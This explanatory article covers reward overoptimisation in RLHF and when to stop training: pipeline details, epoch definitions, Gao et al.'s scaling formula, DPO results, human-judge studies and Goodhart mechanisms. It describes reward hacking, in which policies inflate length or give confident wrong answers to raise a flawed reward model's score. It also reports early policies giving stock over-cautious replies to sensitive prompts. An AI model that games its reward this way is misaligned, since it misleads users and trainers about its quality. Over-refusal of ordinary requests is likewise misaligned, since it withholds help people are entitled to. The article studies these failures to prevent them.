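# Early stopping as a safeguard against reward overoptimisation in RLHF

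## What is early stopping in RLHF, and what counts as an epoch?

Early stopping in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means ending a training run, or keeping an earlier version of the model, while the score that the run maximises is still going up. Developers use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers the way people want. The score comes from a second model, which estimates how much people would like a response. Because the estimate is imperfect, a language model that trains against it for long enough can keep scoring higher while its responses get worse. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give this decline as the reason teams commonly train for only a few epochs, or passes over the training prompts.

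### The pipeline

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model. Two OpenAI papers set the pattern that most later work follows. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

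RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train the language model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting model is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

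Next the developers collect preference comparisons. The model generates several responses to the same prompt and people judge which is better. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. From these judgements the developers train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

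$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters. A gap of one point amounts to a prediction that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of two points to 88%.

The reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgements were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. That is not far below the ceiling, since the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

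The last stage, policy gradient, needs no new human judgements. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, which is an estimate of what the policy would normally earn on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become a little more probable and those with a negative advantage a little less. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch. This stage uses no example answers, so it can only shift probability towards those of the policy's own responses that scored well, whatever the reason for their scores. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which estimates the baseline with an additional network. Two later methods, RLOO and GRPO,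 instead compare the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

Razin and colleagues write the quantity that policy gradient maximises as

$$\phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ the current policy with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the initial policy and $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL (Kullback-Leibler) distance, which measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. To compute this distance, one samples responses from the current policy, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each is under the current policy than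 under the initial one, and averages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a KL distance of 10 nats, the current policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the initial policy.

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy; at zero there is no penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

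### When the score and the quality part company

The score $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the proxy reward. Developers care about the true reward, which is the quality the score is supposed to represent. In principle, people measure the true reward, but human ratings are expensive, so experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising the proxy so far that further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one.

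The most familiar flaw through which this happens is a bias towards length. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, "Nine minutes for a firm yolk" answers the question, but a reward model can easily learn to give a higher score to a response that puts three paragraphs about saucepans before the same answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the ones that people chose in preference datasets, so length predicts the label even where it adds nothing. Stiennon and colleagues measured the bias using edits that improved summaries by shortening them. Human evaluators favoured the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the study's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

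Policy gradient turns a modest bias towards longer responses into a large change in behaviour, because lengthening a response is far easier than improving it. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training increased the average response of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The chat scores also rose, but the extra length makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better responses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Developers call it reward hacking when a policy earns its score through such a flaw instead of through better responses.

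### Three meanings of "epoch"

Advice to train "for a few epochs" is ambiguous because the RLHF pipeline contains several loops, and the literature uses "epoch" for all of them.

An epoch of policy gradient training is one pass over the training prompts. Unlike in supervised learning, a second epoch doesn't repeat the same examples, because the policy generates new responses to the prompts on each pass. This is the sense of "epoch" that matters for early stopping, and the one used below unless otherwise stated.

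PPO adds an inner loop. Generating responses is slow, so the algorithm can go over the same batch several times before discarding it. Schulman and colleagues call each of these passes an epoch too. This reuse works badly with ordinary policy gradient methods, because the policy soon differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO therefore clips the objective so that once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping keeps the policy near the version that generated the current batch, but many small updates can still take it far from the initial policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*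 uses separate counters for the outer and inner loops, as does the pseudocode in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which distinguishes "iterations" from "epochs per iteration".

Finally, an epoch of reward-model training is one pass over the preference data, and it is over before policy gradient starts. InstructGPT has a value for each:

| Loop | What one epoch covers | Epochs for InstructGPT |
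|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | every training prompt once | about 8 (256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts) |
| PPO's inner loop | every response in the current batch once | 1 |
| Reward-model training | every preference comparison once | 1 |

The figure of 16 epochs also reported for InstructGPT is the number of passes the supervised comparison models made over the human-written answers.

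The number of epochs in a run is the number of steps times the prompts per step, divided by the prompts in the set. For example, if a team has 10,000 prompts and draws a batch of 500 at each step, one epoch takes 20 steps. A run of 60 steps then lasts three epochs and, with one response per prompt, uses 30,000 responses. If PPO splits each batch into minibatches of 100 and goes over the batch once, the run makes 300 gradient updates. If PPO goes over each batch four times, which is called four inner epochs, the run makes 1,200 updates but still lasts three epochs.

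If the team instead draws two responses per prompt but keeps 500 responses in a batch, each step covers only 250 prompts and a full pass takes 40 steps. Software that counts responses will report two epochs when the policy has seen each prompt once. For example, Razin and colleagues' main runs lasted six epochs by the count of TRL, the software library they used, but a full pass over their 8,284 prompts took two of those epochs, so the policy went through the prompts about three times.

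Even a correct epoch count is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place, because the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. Suppose a second team repeats the 60-step run with the same prompts and number of responses, but at twice the learning rate. The run still lasts three epochs, but each update is about twice as large. For small movements, the KL distance scales with the square of how far the policy moves, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. As a rough estimate, the second policy therefore ends up with about four times the KL distance from the initial policy. Stopping after three epochs is comparable between projects only if they use the same learning rate, batch size and penalty.

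KL distance is a better but imperfect measure. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare different optimisation methods.

### Overoptimisation is not overfitting

Early stopping is an old technique for preventing overfitting in supervised learning. The developer sets some labelled examples aside, trains on the rest and tracks the error on both. Both errors fall while the model learns general patterns. When the model begins to memorise the training examples, the error on the held-out examples starts to rise, and the developer stops training. The method works because the held-out examples have correct answers from the same source as the training examples.

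Held-out prompts in policy-gradient training come with no such answers. The reward model scores the responses to them, with the same flaws it has on the training prompts. A policy that has learned that longer answers score higher will also write longer answers to new prompts, so its proxy reward will rise there too. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, says that an overfitted model fails to generalise, whereas an overoptimised one really does get better at the proxy, but "the metric itself was never quite right". He adds in *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course that the improvement in the proxy extends to the validation set. Stiennon and colleagues, however, wrote "overfits" for what later authors call overoptimisation.

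Razin and colleagues evaluated their policies on training prompts and on a separate test set, and found nearly identical rewards after the six TRL epochs. They attribute this to the runs being short, so a much longer run might still overfit its prompts. A gap between training and test rewards would be a warning of overfitting, but similar rewards on both sets don't show that the reward still tracks quality.

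Ordinary overfitting does occur in reward-model training, where early stopping based on held-out data works. Ouyang and colleagues found that training the reward model for more than one epoch quickly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons, so they trained for one. Even a single epoch caused overfitting when they shuffled all the comparisons together. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so the model saw each response eight times in one epoch. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch fixed this. The held-out comparisons could reveal the overfitting because people had labelled them.

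When the same team did supervised fine-tuning, the loss on held-out answers began to worsen after one epoch, but the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving with further training, and the team trained for 16 epochs. Stopping when the held-out loss began to worsen would have produced a model that people liked less.

### Three forms of early stopping

In supervised learning, early stopping usually means monitoring validation loss and ending training when it stops improving. In RLHF, the term is used more loosely for three procedures, which require different things of the team.

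A team can fix the length of a training run in advance. Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 responses, regardless of model size, and Razin and colleagues set some of their runs to two epochs and others to six. With a fixed length, the team doesn't have to measure true reward during the run, but it has to rely on experience with earlier runs, which is no longer useful when the reward model or the learning rate changes.

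Alternatively, the team can track some quantity during the run and act when it crosses a threshold. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a similar approach, used to train the reasoning model of that name. The reward models scored longer outputs higher regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and checks before training often failed to prevent this bias from taking hold. The developers therefore monitored output length throughout the run, and when they saw the policy exploiting the bias, they recalibrated the reward model and continued training. A stopping rule would need the same monitoring but would end the run at that point.

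The remaining option is to let the run finish, saving checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way, and then choose among them. This uses more compute, because some of the training is discarded, but the team can see the whole curve before deciding. The choice then depends on what the team measures. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning over others that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. Ouyang and colleagues chose among their supervised models by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did. That was reasonable because those models had never trained against the reward model. Among the checkpoints of a policy gradient run, the same criterion would tend to select the latest one, since the run is optimising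 the proxy reward.

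## What happens to the true reward when a run goes on too long?

In most experiments that measure it, the true reward rises early in training, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. If the run is long enough, the true reward can fall all the way back to its starting level. The last checkpoint can therefore be worse than one from halfway through.

Tracing this curve with human judges takes many comparisons. Suppose people prefer one checkpoint's responses to a fixed set of reference answers 65% of the time, and a later checkpoint's 60% of the time. Separating the two figures by two standard errors takes about 750 comparisons per checkpoint, and a curve needs many checkpoints. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement by using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

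### An experiment with a gold reward model

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest for validation. They excluded two smaller proxies because they ranked pairs hardly better than chance.

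In the main experiments, the policy was a 1.2B model from the GPT-3 series, already fine-tuned with supervision for two epochs. The team trained it with PPO against one proxy at a time, with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

The gold reward rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

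$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy and the logarithm is natural. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to the measurements. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the gain gives way to a loss sooner. The proxy reward has no comparable downturn. At larger distances it grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so its curve gives no sign of where the gold reward peaked.

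The formula can't hold near $d=0$, where its infinite slope would mean that the first tiny change to the policy improved responses at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why they kept the formula. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula was much worse at predicting the later part of a run from the earlier part. A power law also avoids the infinite slope but needs a third constant, and the best fits made that constant so small that the power law was almost the same as the logarithm.

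### Where the peak lies

The formula gives the best stopping point directly. The gold reward peaks where the slope of $R$ is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Substituting $d^*$ back into the formula gives the height of the peak, $R^*=\beta d^*$.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, then $d^*=e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20 nats. The gain peaks there at about 1.8, so the average response scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the initial policy's average.

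With these values, the formula's failure near zero affects only the very beginning of a run. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that, in this model, no policy at a KL distance of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. With $\sigma=1$, the formula exceeds that limit only below about 0.13 nats, while its peak is at 20 nats.

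The location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants, because the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ appears in an exponent. Raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 7, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106. The constants differ between reward models, so a KL distance that worked in one project may be far too large or too small for the next.

### What a mistimed stop costs

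The formula also shows how much a team loses by missing the peak. Suppose training ends at $c$ times the best distance, so that $d=cd^*$. Then

$$\frac{R(cd^*)}{R^*}=c\,(1-\log c).$$

Both constants cancel, so the fraction of the peak gain that survives depends only on how far the stopping point was from the best one, as measured by $c$. The KL distance in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and $c$ is approximately the number of steps taken divided by the best number. The percentages below are calculated from the fitted formula, not measured, and the middle columns use the illustrative constants.

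| Steps, relative to the best number | KL distance (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 11 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45 | 1.6 | 89% |
| 2 | 80 | 1.1 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 181 | −0.5 | −30% |

Stopping anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the best number of steps keeps roughly nine-tenths of the gain in true reward, so a team doesn't need to find the peak exactly.

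Outside that range, stopping late is more dangerous than stopping early. A policy trained for half the best number of steps keeps 85% of the maximum gain, and one trained for twice the best number keeps 61%. At about 2.7 times the best number (exactly $e$), the policy is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Under the formula, a run that stops before the peak always keeps part of the gain. But for small errors, stopping early and stopping late lose similar amounts. If the best number is 100 steps, stopping at 50 loses 15% of the gain and stopping at 150 loses 11%.

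The asymmetry grows when a team has to estimate the constants. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 0.4. A team that estimates 0.5 expects an earlier peak, stops at about 0.6 times the best distance and loses 9% of the gain. A team that estimates 0.3 stops at 2.3 times the best distance and loses 62%. Both estimates are off by 0.1, but the team with the lower, more optimistic one loses nearly seven times as much. A team that is unsure about its reward model therefore has good reason to stop early.

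These conversions from distance to steps assume that the policy moves at a steady pace. Many runs reduce the learning rate during training, which makes later steps smaller. In such a run, doubling the number of steps less than doubles $d$, and stopping late lowers the true reward by less than the amount shown in the table.

### Does a larger policy reach its peak sooner?

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for a larger policy as for a smaller one. They trained a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy against the same 12-million-parameter proxy to test whether a more capable policy would find a reward model's flaws faster and so need an earlier stop. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The results were similar with a 3B proxy.

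The larger policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps. If the true reward peaks at the same distance for both policies, the larger one needs more steps to get there, at least with these training settings. A team that tunes its stopping point on a small policy would then do better to apply the same KL distance to a larger one than the same number of steps.

The evidence is thin because it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends may not hold for models that can.

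### A similar curve without policy gradient

The decline also occurs without PPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve with methods that use neither policy gradient nor a separate reward model. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO measures both probabilities relative to the initial policy, and a coefficient controls how far the policy can move from it.

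The experiments used the Reddit summarisation data and models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters from Pythia, an open model family. The team trained each model with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of the coefficient. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL distance increased, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. The team found similar trends with a Google Gemma 2 model and with a dataset of conversations.

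In runs with a loose constraint, performance peaked after the policy had trained on only a quarter of the data and then declined, so even a single epoch can be too long. An epoch here is one pass over fixed preference pairs, so the figure can't be carried over to PPO. The training statistics would not have revealed the decline, because neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably indicated the win rate.

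Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula from the PPO experiments fitted their own results well, with GPT-4's win rates in place of gold reward. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, and it predicts different losses from stopping too early or too late. Gao and colleagues had used a quadratic of this kind, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, for best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

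Under the quadratic formula, stopping at $c$ times the best distance keeps $c(2-c)$ of the peak gain. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 75% of the gain, compared with 85% under the logarithmic formula. Stopping at twice the best distance keeps none of it, compared with 61% under the logarithmic formula. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but under both formulas, going twice as far as the best distance loses more of the gain than going half as far.

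The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation at any setting. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO also kept the policy closer to its starting point than DPO did at the same coefficient, so these runs may not have moved far enough to reach a peak in true reward.

Model size mattered more here than in the PPO experiments. The 1B models moved furthest from their starting point and declined almost immediately, while the 6.9B models were less prone to overoptimisation. The two results are consistent because the policy in DPO and its relatives also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. The PPO experiments changed only the size of the policy.

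### Later evidence

The most recent follow-up to Gao and colleagues' work uses stronger models but not policy gradient. Aouad and colleagues took a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with a method that reweights the initial policy's responses. In their formula, the gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the KL distance until it reaches a limit set by the amount of preference data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

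That curve levels off but does not turn down. Their theory also includes a case in which, even with an imperfect proxy, the policy keeps a guaranteed share of the attainable gain however far optimisation goes. An imperfect reward model is therefore not enough to make the true reward collapse. Whether the true reward falls or just stops rising depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

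The rise and fall in true reward recurs in quite different settings, but the IPO runs show that it doesn't appear in all of them. That is a reason for caution about the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which calls the pattern of overoptimisation "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. The survey also describes recent work on generative reward models, which produce their judgements as text. Models that reasoned before judging did better on validation tasks than those that answered directly, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when they were used to train a policy.

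### What human judges found

All the curves so far use a model as the judge. A gold reward model could understate the decline if it shares flaws with the proxy, because a policy that exploits a shared flaw will score well on both. Gao and colleagues suggest that correlation between reward models may make their set-up unrepresentative. The gold model could also overstate the decline. Late in a run, the policy's responses may be unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and a low gold score may then be a poor guide to what people would think.

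One of their examples shows how poorly a gold score can reflect good judgement. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored the right answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and a response about potholes that damage passing vehicles at 0.55.

The clearest decline in quality as judged by humans comes from the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained policies against an early 1.3B reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the initial policy than others. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries. Policies that had moved a little were better than the initial policy. With more optimisation, the labelers' preference fell increasingly far below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

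The most extreme example in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" is a policy with a KL distance of 250 nats. The paper describes its summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still convey the rough gist of the post. The policies used for the main results were at 14 and 18 nats. Labelers preferred summaries from the smaller model, which has 1.3B parameters, to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

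This confirms that people see both the improvement and the decline, but each point on the curve is a separate finished run. The curve therefore compares policies that ended at different distances from their starting point, and doesn't follow a single policy as training continues. A single policy's curve would match this one if the true reward depended only on KL distance, as Gao and colleagues found in their setting.

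Stiennon and colleagues found a similar decline when they optimised ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference. They used best-of-n sampling and measured human preference as $n$ increased to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the learned reward models. The problem therefore also affects fixed formulas that only roughly track quality.

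In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saved snapshots of 52B policies during individual PPO runs and asked crowdworkers to compare them. Their KL penalty was so weak that it took only 0.1 points off the reward at a KL divergence of 100 nats, which their runs rarely reached. The runs were therefore close to the unpenalised ones in the gold-model experiments.

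Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings improved considerably during training, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. They report no decline, perhaps because their runs ended before the peak or because the true reward levelled off. Together, the two human studies show a decline across separate runs and a growing gap within single runs, but neither follows a single run through a peak and into decline.

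Bai and colleagues also split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one as the proxy reward during PPO and the other only to score the same policy. They tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At every size, the two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the independent model gave lower scores than the proxy. According to Lambert, gains on the proxy stopped carrying over to the independent model at about 150,000 training samples.

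The separation shows that some of the proxy's later gains came from quirks of its half of the data, but it can't reveal flaws that both halves share. If crowdworkers throughout the dataset favoured confident answers, for example, both reward models would learn to favour them, and their scores would rise together. For this reason, Bai and colleagues say the experiments are not conclusive. The true reward may therefore have started to fall behind before the two scores separated.

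In the same work, the team concluded that training at an early stage of the project had gone too far for harmlessness and probably not far enough for helpfulness. Many of the policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as recommending therapy when a user expressed mild displeasure. When the team scored helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the very top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within it. Stopping sooner would have reduced the stock replies but also made the policy less helpful, so the team instead trained on a larger share of requests for help.

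## Why does the true reward fall while the reward model's score keeps rising?

The proxy reward keeps rising because policy gradient raises it directly. The true reward rises with it only while higher-scoring responses are also better, and training gradually runs out of such improvements. Gao and colleagues discuss this in terms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into several effects. Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the scores and makes the true reward lag behind the proxy. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy towards responses on which the proxy no longer tracks quality, and it can make the true reward fall.

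### Selection on noise

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error unrelated to quality. A response can then score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Policy gradient makes both kinds of response more probable, so part of every gain in score comes from the error.

Let $X$ be the true reward, $Z$ the error and $\hat X=X+Z$ the score. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the average true reward of responses with a score of $\hat x$ is

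$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and responses that score two points above average are only one point better on average.

This formula can't produce a peak, because the fraction is constant and positive. Each extra point of proxy reward adds the same amount of true reward. More noise flattens the line but doesn't turn it downwards. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved.

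*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimisation on true reward can depend heavily on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Light-tailed errors have extreme values that become rarer at least exponentially fast, while heavy-tailed errors have extreme values much more often. If the error is independent of quality and both are light-tailed, the true reward can grow without limit as optimisation increases, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the highest scores are due almost entirely to it rather than to quality. As the score needed to keep a response rises, the average true reward of the kept responses then returns to its level before selection.

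Independent noise in the reward model's score can make the true reward rise and then fall, but not below its starting level, because better responses always have at least as good a chance of reaching a given score as worse ones.

Heavy tails also seem an unlikely explanation for the declines in experiments. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues think the gold reward fell because the errors depended on quality.

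One of their examples shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its scores for middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, have an error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a score of 6 almost always belongs to a middling response with a large positive error, because responses with a true quality of 6 are far rarer. As optimisation grows stronger, the average true reward therefore approaches 1, the top of the middling range, instead of growing without limit as it would if the errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but the better middling responses can reach a high score with a smaller error, so they eventually make up most of the highest-scoring responses.

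### Departure from the training data

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall. In their example, longer responses are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to score them higher. Policy gradient then lengthens the responses until they are longer than any in that data. At some point extra length stops improving the responses, but the score keeps rising.

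They interpret the noise as the reason the gold reward climbs less steeply than the proxy at first, and the failures outside the training data as the source of most of $\beta$, the constant that bends the fitted curve down. The experiments did not separate the two effects.

Such failures are possible because the preference data don't determine the scores of responses that nobody compared. If people compared only responses A and B, the reward model's score for a third response, C, depends on how the model generalises.

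*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributes overoptimisation to this uncertainty combined with the policy's drift away from the data, and illustrates it with DPO. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beats B. Minimising the DPO loss drives the probability of B to zero but doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that starts with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% can end with 50%, 0% and 50%. Its average true reward falls from 0.675 to 0.5, even though the policy fits the preference data perfectly.

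A language model normally gives every possible response some probability from the start, and training makes rare responses common, so it is slightly misleading to say that a policy "reaches" new responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the responses the reward model misjudges can therefore be close to the initial policy's usual behaviour, and the error can still become serious once training concentrates probability on them.

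### A flaw that starts at one in a thousand

Suppose someone asks a policy how long to boil an egg, and it gives one of three answers: a vague one, a correct one, or a long, confident explanation with the wrong time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the long, wrong answer a 2. The initial policy gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001.

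To optimise the policy by an amount $t$, multiply the initial probability $\pi_0(y)$ of each answer by a factor that grows with its proxy reward $r(y)$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities still add up to one:

$$\pi_t(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{t\,r(y')}}.$$

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that this is also the best possible policy under a KL penalty, with a larger $t$ for a weaker penalty. We can also reasonably think of $t$ as training time. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same multiplication when a diffusion model (used mainly to generate images) is trained over repeated rounds without a term that ties it to its initial version.

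| $t$ | Vague | Correct | Long and wrong | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 81.8% | 1.5% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 88.9% | 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 85.9% | 11.8% | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 72.4% | 26.9% | 1.26 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 49.6% | 50.2% | 1.50 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 11.8% | 88.2% | 1.88 | −0.76 |

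The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward more than doubles by $t=3$, returns to about zero at $t=6$ and reaches −0.76 at $t=8$. Up to $t=2$ the two rewards are almost equal, because nearly all the change comes from correct answers replacing vague ones. By $t=4$ few vague answers remain, so further gains in the proxy reward can come mainly from long, wrong answers replacing correct ones.

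The flaw matters only late because the policy starts out giving 399 correct answers for every long, wrong one. Each unit of $t$ multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by $e$, or about 2.7, so the two become equally likely when $e^t=399$, at $t\approx 6$. Making the flaw ten times rarer would only delay this to $t\approx 8.3$. The size of the error matters more. If the reward model gave the wrong answer a 3 instead of a 2, the two would be equally likely at $t\approx 3$.

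Testing the reward model beforehand would barely reveal the problem. It correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different answers from the initial policy, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rewards. Someone who read 100 of the initial policy's answers would have about a 10% chance of seeing the long, wrong one. When the pairs come from the policy at $t=6$, the unchanged reward model ranks fewer than 1% of them correctly.

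The slope of the true reward has a simple formula. Under this update, it equals the covariance between the true and proxy rewards over the answers that the current policy gives:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\text{true}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\text{true},\text{proxy}).$$

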